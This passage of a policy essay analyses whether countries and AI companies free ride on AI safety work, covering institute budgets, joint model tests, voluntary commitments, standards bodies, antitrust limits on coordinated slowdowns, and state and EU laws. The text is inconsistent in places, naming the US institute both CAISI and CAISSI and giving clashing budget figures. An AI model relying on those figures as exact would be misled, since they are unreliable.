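Figures for the smaller members are less reliable. *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, an anonymous online directory, lists CA$50 million over five years for Canada and S$10 million a year for Singapore. It also lists a yearly budget of 10 to 20 million won for South Korea's institute, which has more than 30 staff. That would not pay one researcher, so the directory's other figures may also be unreliable.

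The table compares the four budgets with national income, using rounded 2025 figures of $30 trillion for the United States, $4 trillion for Britain, $2.3 trillion for Canada and $570 billion for Singapore.

| Member | Yearly budget | In US dollars | Dollars per million dollars of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (2026–27) | £60 million | about $80 million | 20 |
| Singapore (undated) | S$10 million | about $8 million | 13 |
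| Canada (average over five years) | CA$10 million | about $7 million | 3 |
| United States (2026) | $10 million | $10 million | 0.3 |

Relative to national income, Britain spends about 60 times as much on its institute as the United States spends on CAISI. To match that share, Congress would have to give CAISI roughly $600 million a year.

The gap is even wider relative to the size of each country's AI industry. Most of the leading developers are American, and Britain's best-known developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. CAISSI's budget equals 0.06 percent of the revenue that Anthropic alone reported in its prospectus.

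Few of these bodies can compel developers to act. The directory lists the EU's AI Office as the only one with binding regulatory power, which it could begin to use in August 2026. CAISSI relies on voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The British institute also lacks direct regulatory powers, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with more influence across its own government than CAISSI has.

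### Does the largest AI power pay most?

Judged by the institutes' budgets, the United States pays far less than its share of joint AI testing and research. The exploitation hypothesis predicts that it will pay more than its share, because it has the largest AI industry and the largest economy. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer reports a smaller gap, with the British institute having almost six times the budget and more than three times the staff.

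These budgets leave out some American spending. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in a letter to Congress that NIST received $55 million for AI research and measurement in 2026, including CAISI's $10 million. That is still less than the British institute's budget. But NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce that also includes the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Security Agency. If those agencies together spend more than $25 million a year on testing AI, the American total is higher than the British institute's budget. A fair comparison would also have to include spending by Britain's security agencies.

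British taxpayers have paid for testing that made American companies' AI models safer. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a document describing the risks of each major model they release. Transformer found that the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found weaknesses that the companies could not publish, because it works with agencies that keep secrets.

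Britain also keeps some of the benefit. Its institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and advises regulators, and both can use what it learns about new models. This makes testing a joint product, which gives Britain a reason to pay for tests even if other countries use the results for free.

Smaller members that rely on Britain and the United States for testing may be specialising rather than free riding. One thorough test of a given model for a given danger may be enough, so a Canadian institute that repeated a British test would often waste its money. Leaving the test to Britain would be sensible if Canada did something else that was useful to Britain. Canada's paper for the network, on how much evaluators should reveal about their methods, is a small contribution of this kind.

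Relative to national income, Singapore's budget is about 40 times CAISSI's, if the directory is right. Small members as a group are therefore not the obvious free riders. None of these figures shows whether a member spends less because Britain spends more.

### Joint tests and access to new models

Members of the network have run three joint tests. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, on its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. In early 2025 Singapore led a test of two more downloadable models in ten languages, from Kiswahili to Telugu. Members used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to see whether safeguards that worked in English also worked in other languages.

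A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea also took part, but the United States did not. The testers drew their tasks from public benchmarks and concentrated on problems with the testing methods, because agents were still new and hard to test consistently.

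The members mainly shared prompts, methods and lessons. A small institute could contribute a good deal, because speakers of Kiswahili or Telugu are more useful for such a test than a large budget. The exercises depended on combining many members' work, and the results covered more languages than any one institute would probably have tested alone.

Tests of unreleased models are different because the developer decides who may see a model before its launch, and most leading developers are American. Doubling the budget of Kenya's institute would not give it access to OpenAI's next model, whereas a British tester with an agreement can find a weakness while there is still time to fix it. The most valuable tests are therefore a club good, and the companies decide who has access.

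Access to models does not fully explain who contributes. CAISSI has agreements with developers but seems to produce less than the British institute, which has a larger budget and more staff. Developers may also prefer to open their models to testers who find serious faults, in which case a larger budget helps an institute gain access by letting it hire experts. The EU's AI Office can rely on law for access. If it starts to find weaknesses that voluntary testers missed, lack of access was holding other members back. If it finds few despite its powers, skilled staff are probably scarcer than access.

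### The shared report and the shared fund

Governments asked for the *International AI Safety Report* at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and independent researchers write it without needing access to secret models. Bengio and colleagues list a secretariat of 14 people for the 2026 edition, nine from the AI Security Institute and five from Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The British government owns the copyright. If each of the AI Security Institute's nine staff costs £100,000 a year, Britain's share of the secretariat costs £900,000, or 1.5 percent of the institute's budget. One country can easily afford that, so governments don't need a formula for dividing the cost.

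Nominating someone to the report's advisory panel takes few resources and commits a government to very little, since the panel gives only technical feedback and endorses no policy. The printed list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, which had nominated a panel member for the first edition. The American government can still read the report for free, and American expertise went into it. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT helped write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among its reviewers.

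Governments have also pooled money through the Alignment Project, the research fund that received OpenAI's £5.6 million. Its public backers include British, Canadian and Australian bodies. How much each government gave is unclear, but donors other than OpenAI, public and private, supplied at most £21.4 million of the fund's £27 million. The British institute's annual budget is nearly three times that sum. The joint product model predicts this difference, since a grant for published research helps every country equally.

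OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project is about three quarters of what Congress gave CAISI for 2026. Comparisons of government spending leave out some of the American contribution to shared safety research because it comes from companies.

### American and Chinese participation since 2025

The United States has stayed in the network but changed its aims there. In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from its institute's name. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security, and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The institute's tasks now include protecting American technology from what it considers needless foreign regulation.

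It still hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025. NIST (2026) notes that the consensus reached there reflects many of the American body's efforts, and that it will keep advocating for American interests in the network. Influence over how other countries test American products is a private benefit, and it costs little if the main expense is sending experts to meetings.

The institute then lost much of its leadership. Fortune (2026) reports that in April the administration dismissed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, and replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. Fall resigned within months, and in November the head of NIST was still filling in. ABC News also reports that the institute stopped publishing its safety assessments, that in August Congress began asking why, and that officials there had recently been asked to report informally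 to a White House office.

Free riding explains a small budget better than it explains why these test results are unpublished, because an institute saves almost nothing by withholding results once it has tested a model. Secrecy, political caution or the lack of a permanent director would be a better explanation.

China has its own institute, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), but it is not in the network. In July 2025 China proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. China's absence from the network is poor evidence of free riding. One of CAISSI's official tasks is to look for hidden malicious behaviour in "adversary" systems, and it has assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2, so the two countries would find it hard to share sensitive tests even if both wanted to. China does take part in the *International AI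 Safety Report*, where members share only published science.

### Free riding or a different view of the danger

CAISI's small budget could reflect free riding or a different view of the danger. The United States can use Britain's findings, the network's guidance and the *International AI Safety Report* without paying more. But an administration that regarded most safety work as an obstacle to American companies would spend little whatever Britain did.

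The administration's budget request for 2027 favours the second explanation. It would raise CAISSI's funding from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's total budget, excluding projects that Congress added, by 28 percent (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gives CAISSI's new total as $27 million and adds that the request would pay for 34 new AI posts. The stated purpose is to speed up American innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure "dominance over foreign competitors". The money would also pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats, which could protect other countries if CAISSI shared the results. The administration seems willing to pay for testing when it expects the United States to keep much of the benefit.

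In June 2026 a US House committee approved a bill authorising $20 million a year for the institute. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the institute needed. According to Roll Call, the debate was about the institute's workload, and no one suggested that Britain was already doing the job. The debate therefore gives no sign of free riding, though a free rider would not necessarily admit to it in public.

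At $100 million, the American institute would have a larger budget than the British one, but only about a sixth as large as a share of national income. If American spending rose that much while British spending stayed the same, it would suggest that America's view of the danger had been the main obstacle to spending more. The British budget is due to fall by 9 percent in 2026–27, but that cut is too small to show whether partners that spend a few million dollars each would spend more when Britain spends less.

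The gap in American publications is more promising, because it isn't obviously connected to any change in the danger. If Japan or Canada starts assessing Chinese models to replace the missing American assessments, that would suggest it had been relying on them. If no other member fills the gap, the others may not have valued the reports much, or may lack the staff. Records of budget negotiations could help distinguish these possibilities, especially if they show that a finance ministry refused money on the grounds that an ally was already running the tests.

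Figures for testing by American defence and intelligence agencies would matter even more. If these agencies spent $300 million a year and shared nothing, the United States would be buying a great deal of safety for itself and withholding it from its partners. The partners would then do better to ask for the test results than for a larger American payment into a joint fund.

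## Joint AI standards: who wrote, signed and followed them

A company contributes to a joint standard by sending people to help write it and later by bearing the cost of complying with it. The cost of complying is usually much larger. Suppose a developer lends a standards committee five engineers who each cost $300,000 a year, or $1.5 million in total. If the standard delays a model that would have earned $5 million a day, the developer loses the same amount in about seven hours. A company can therefore contribute generously to drafting and still free ride by cutting corners on compliance.

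### The European standards for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, but leaves the technical details to standards. If a company follows a standard that the European Commission has accepted, the law presumes that the company meets the matching requirement. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management and human oversight, by the end of April 2025.

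CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who write their AI standards. National standards bodies nominate the experts, and employers cover their time and travel. The EU subsidises groups that represent consumers, workers and small firms, and a programme called StandICT gives grants to individual experts. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of the AI committee. It found that 55 percent of them came from companies or consultancies and 9 percent from civil society.

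Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google all had people on the committee, although each could have free ridden by letting others write the standard and then using it. A company that helps to write a standard can steer it towards what the company already does, so drafting brings a large private benefit as well as a shared one. Consumer groups and small firms may have as much to gain from a good standard, but they can't easily spare an engineer for years of meetings. The subsidies help them take part, which affects whose interests the standard serves more than whether it gets written.

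The standards are nevertheless late. In April 2025 CEN and CENELEC told the broadcaster Euronews that the work would run into 2026, with editing, assessment by the Commission, consultation and voting still to come. That October they adopted emergency measures under which a small group would finish the most delayed drafts and a standard could skip its final vote if it had passed an earlier one. A month later the Commission proposed to postpone the duties for AI uses such as hiring, which were due to apply in August 2026, to as late as December 2027, partly because the standards were not ready.

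Most of this delay seems to come from disagreement and the difficulty of the task. The committee works by consensus, and for the first year the law was still changing. The committee also could not simply copy international standards. The Commission's research service explained in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) that those standards mostly treat risk as a threat to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act protects other people's health, safety and rights.

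Free riding may have made the delay worse. A group with many members can still have too few people drafting if each member hopes that another will write the next chapter. Some companies also had a reason to welcome the delay because it postponed their own duties. A record of who drafted what would help separate these explanations, but it would still be hard to tell a member that blocked a text to get a weaker rule from one that blocked it for technical reasons.

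### ISO/IEC 42001

International standards bodies finished ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, well before any of the European standards, and it demands less than they do. To manage its AI work under the standard, an organisation must have a policy, make someone responsible, assess how its systems affect people and review the results, but the standard sets no limit on what a model may do.

National delegations write ISO standards, and here too the experts' employers mostly pay for their time. ISO sells the text for around 200 Swiss francs, which nearly any company can afford, so a firm that sent nobody benefits almost as much as one that sent a team. Enough companies took part anyway, for the same reasons as in Europe.

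Complying with the standard also benefits the company itself, because an outside auditor can certify that it complies and business customers like to see the certificate. Amazon's cloud division announced its certification in late 2024, and Anthropic did so in January 2025. The auditor checks how the company manages AI, so a developer could hold the certificate and still release a model that helps people make weapons. Auditors in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program likewise checked management systems.

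### What companies did about their promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models, to protect model weights and to report publicly on what their systems could do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each promise.

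| When the companies signed | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13% |
| All companies | 16 | 53% |

OpenAI had the highest score, 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company that guards its weights well but discloses nothing also scores zero, so what is most likely lacking is proof of good security. Developers have a strong private reason to guard their weights but less reason to prove that they do, because the proof mostly helps everyone else and may give thieves a few hints.

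The gap between the groups is also hard to interpret. The companies that signed first include most of the leading developers, which had more to disclose. Some later signatories, such as Adobe, do not build the kind of model the White House wrote the promises for. Apple earns more than almost any other signatory but had the lowest average in the table, so the scores do not support the idea that the largest members do the most, at least if size means revenue.

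Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made around the Seoul summit of May 2024, each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to name the level of risk it would consider intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

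Sixteen companies signed at first, and four joined later. When METR compared the frameworks in 2025, only 12 of the 20 companies had published one. Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI were among those that missed the deadline. xAI, now SpaceXAI, published a draft on time and promised a final version within three months, but took six.

The frameworks that companies published were weak. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the results ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would accept or specify which capabilities would make them pause development.

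The same study found that a company would score 52 percent if it adopted the best practices already present across the 12 frameworks. The frameworks are public, so each company could have copied its rivals' best ideas with little effort, but none had done so. A lack of shared knowledge does not explain the low scores. The companies may have been unwilling to bind themselves to practices that would slow them down, which would be closer to corner-cutting than to free riding.

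These scores measure what the companies wrote; their conduct is harder to observe. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the safety document that normally accompanies such a release, and published one some weeks later. In August *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The two sides could disagree because the promise set no deadline for the document. Google was not relying on anyone else's work, since no rival could have written a report on Google's model.

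### The EU code of practice

Thirteen independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. More than 1,000 participants commented on it, so companies could argue over the text but did not write it. The drafters missed their deadline of May 2025 and finished that July, a few weeks before the legal duties it covers began. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most powerful models.

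Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act applies whether or not a company signs. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that does not sign has to prove it some other way and can expect more questions from the EU's AI Office. The Commission also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith during the first year if they had not yet put every measure in place. Both benefits are selective incentives that do not require the Commission to punish anyone.

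By August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others were small firms whose models fell far below the threshold for the safety chapter, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how much safety work the code produced. Mistral AI signed this code after missing the Seoul deadline, which suggests that it responds more to law than to summits.

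Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not listed as signatories either. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach.

xAI's choice is the opposite of what free riding would predict. The safety chapter is the part that protects other people most, and a company trying to live off its rivals' efforts would have refused that part first. Meta's refusal is more ambiguous. It may have hoped to benefit from public trust in a code that others followed, but it remained subject to the same law, and refusing brought it extra scrutiny. Its stated objection to the content is at least as good an explanation.

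### The White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles

Meta did sign a later American document, the White House accord, also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It joined Anthropic, Google, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in the accord on 29 September 2026. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord has four points and focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe the commitments as voluntary.

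LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that the accord now requires the companies to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026. Internal controls and independent committees to review compliance are due a month later. Semafor called these deadlines binding, but LaCasse notes that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one.

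All four tasks concern organisation. A company can create a safety team by the end of the year by renaming an existing team. The partnerships with evaluators will be more informative, because an outsider can confirm whether they exist and what access they give the evaluators. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

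The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are looser still. King Charles III invited AI companies and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on relations between Britain and the United States, then drafted ten principles over about two months. The signatories, which include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, agreed to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. Other principles cover fairness, human dignity and environmental protection.

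LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They are not a statute or a treaty and carry no published penalty, so they probably create no legal duty by themselves. A court or consumer regulator might still treat a signed promise as evidence that a company misled its customers, but the principles' general wording would make that difficult. Two companies could both claim to build honest models while doing very different amounts of testing, and an inspector would have no threshold to check them against.

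Free riding on such a document is almost impossible, because signing requires so little that there is hardly any contribution to withhold. The document may be a useful first step towards something more precise, but it also lets a company appear to contribute, which can reduce pressure for rules that would require more of it.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The most ambitious plan for a joint body began with a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed an American standards body modeled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. The body would use a set of benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, and would test those models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Non-frontier models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

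Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis wanted it to have substantial funding, mostly from industry, and a board with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

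Supporters of the plan included Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted something stronger, a federal agency that could from its first day block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that within three days of the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which the treasury secretary had been involved in developing.

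The effort then lost federal support. Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough backing inside the Trump administration. Hadas Gold (2026) adds in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised the president against the idea. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go ahead without government oversight.

The three companies have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies have not said who else may join, how they will divide the cost or what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules. Hassabis originally hoped to have a body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*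 (2026), and the companies now say the end of that year or early 2027.

Dues are unlikely to be the main obstacle. If the authority had the same budget as the nuclear industry's INPO, about $110 million a year, three equal shares would be about $37 million each, or 0.2 percent of the revenue that Anthropic reports in its prospectus. A 30-day wait before each release could cost much more. If a new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day, the wait would cost $150 million, about four times a year's dues. That cost falls to almost nothing if the developer hands over the model while still finishing its own tests, so the details of the review matter more than the dues.

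### If rivals stay out

A developer outside the authority could read its published standards for free and choose which to follow. It would pay no dues and could release a model while members waited for their results. If it took a quarter of the members' delayed sales in the example, it would gain $37.5 million in sales from each review. Like a reactor start-up outside INPO, it would also benefit from any improvement in the industry's reputation.

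The harm this does depends on the kind of danger. Members' tests would still find faults in members' models, which have many users. But for a catastrophe that any one frontier developer could cause, safety is a weakest-link good, and the authority would have no influence over the developer most likely to cause it. Meta has opposed the idea, and Chinese developers have little reason to submit their models to an American body. Even a member might leave after a bad result, since the planned body has no stated power to make it stay.

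The original proposal dealt with this by making approval a condition of selling in the American market. Without the government, the authority needs another way to penalize developers that stay out. Large customers could insist on certified models, or insurers could charge more to cover uncertified ones, as the nuclear insurer does for badly run plants. These incentives would work best if buyers chose them independently. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to refuse cloud services to any uncertified rival, they would risk an antitrust case.

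In the 1970s, an official on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, who worked for a maker of boiler safety devices, helped write a letter that made a competitor's device look unsafe. The US Supreme Court held the society itself liable in 1982. An AI authority that judged its founders' competitors would need rules to keep the founders' staff out of those decisions.

### Antitrust law and joint restraint

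Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell. It generally allows joint research, and in the United States, research ventures and standards bodies that register with the government face lower antitrust damages. The law is therefore more lenient towards research, which companies can already do alone, than towards agreements to delay releases, even though a company has little reason to delay unless its rivals do too.

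On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that a coordinated slowdown would leave paying customers with a less valuable product. The plaintiffs want to represent all paid subscribers in the country.

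The plaintiffs object to "collective restraint" as a substitute for individual responsibility, not to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety. But competition gives a company little reason to slow down alone. Still, the plaintiffs have a good point that an agreement to sell less can be a cartel whatever its members call it, and that a court cannot easily tell from public statements whether the companies fear a disaster or want less competition.

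If ten million subscribers each lost $1 a month in value for a year, the damage would be $120 million, which American antitrust law would triple to $360 million. The plaintiffs would first have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and several executives may praise the same essay on the same day without having made one.

Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem, writing that the government need not take part in talks between companies but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Felstead (2026) had warned in June, in the legal study *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

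Congress has considered a smaller exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July that would protect companies that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Ashley Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Congress gave similar protection in 2015 to companies that exchange information about cyberattacks, but none of these measures would cover an agreement to delay a model.

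Several politicians and researchers oppose anything broader. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. The Trump administration called the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, consider the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks.

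Some lawyers think AI developers don't need an antitrust exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and that existing routes offer varying degrees of protection and oversight. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be enough for shared tests and incident reports, but probably not for a joint pause, because a regulator's advice does not stop private customers from suing.

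Federal supervision would have given the planned authority better protection against antitrust claims. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that antitrust law must sometimes give way when the SEC actively supervises the same conduct in securities markets. A privately run AI authority could not rely on that reasoning, so when the executive order collapsed, the authority lost a legal defence as well as the power to make rivals join.

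The risk of lawsuits has not stopped the companies from cooperating when they want to. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect competitors that copy their models' outputs. This cooperation protects their own revenue. Six days after the subscribers sued, The Information reported that the companies were pushing ahead with the standards authority. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a joint slowdown, but it is not a reasonable excuse for doing little shared testing or research.

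### Legal duties in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

Laws avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a statute is not making an agreement with its rivals. Laws also remove the choice to stay out. The table compares four laws that apply to developers of advanced models.

| Law | Main safety duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most powerful models, secure them and report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
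| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to the other two states, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The maximum penalties differ widely. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and more for later ones. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, roughly $1 million every half hour, the EU's maximum is about $490 million.

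A fine of $1 million would not deter a developer that expected to gain $5 million a day by releasing a model early. The state laws must therefore rely mostly on publicity, penalties for repeated violations, and the chance that a company's failure to follow its own framework will count against it in a later lawsuit. The EU's fines are large enough to deter companies on their own, if the AI Office is willing to impose them on companies that EU member states want to attract.

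California's law requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes but leaves much of the content to the developer. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, which also gives the company a reason to promise less. Responsible Care had the same weakness because it let each chemical company decide how much to cut its waste. Illinois goes further by requiring yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state to do so. An auditor can establish whether a developer follows its framework, but not whether the framework is good enough.

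The state laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold spares small firms a large expense and makes sense if safety work adds up across companies. It makes less sense for a weakest-link danger, because a start-up with billions of dollars in investment but little revenue could train a frontier model without meeting the same requirements. The laws do at least bind the developer itself, whereas the weak rules in Laufer and colleagues' model bind only the business that adapts the developer's system.

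### Whether the laws changed what developers do

The best-known change, the publication of safety frameworks, came before most of the duties applied. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, when most such measures were still voluntary. California's law took effect in January 2026, and for the leading developers its main requirement largely turned an existing practice into law. The early limits of the Montreal Protocol had done the same for countries that were already cutting their emissions.

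The companies may have acted early because they saw the laws coming. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final framework, then published one in August, less than a month after signing the safety chapter of the EU code. The threat of European enforcement is a plausible reason, since the Seoul promise had been equally clear for more than a year without leading xAI to publish a final framework. But one company's timing is weak evidence, and xAI's release of a much more powerful model that summer could also explain it.

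In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that this one could not. Because of the law, OpenAI now risked a fine rather than only embarrassment, but whether it had complied depended on the wording of a document that it had written and could revise.

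The EU gained the power to impose fines four months ago, and the New York and Illinois laws do not apply yet. Anthropic and OpenAI let in outside evaluators more than a year before Illinois will require audits, perhaps partly to prepare for the law or to influence later rules. A company loses little if a rule it already meets becomes compulsory for its rivals. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for legislation alongside the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them.

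The developers that had done the least on safety will provide the clearest test of the laws. If Meta's disclosures to the AI Office match those of companies that signed the code, or if a developer that never had an outside audit accepts a demanding one in Illinois in 2028, legal requirements will have secured a contribution that voluntary standards did not. If the developers that had done the most carry on as before and the others produce only the required documents, the laws will have affected paperwork more than safety.
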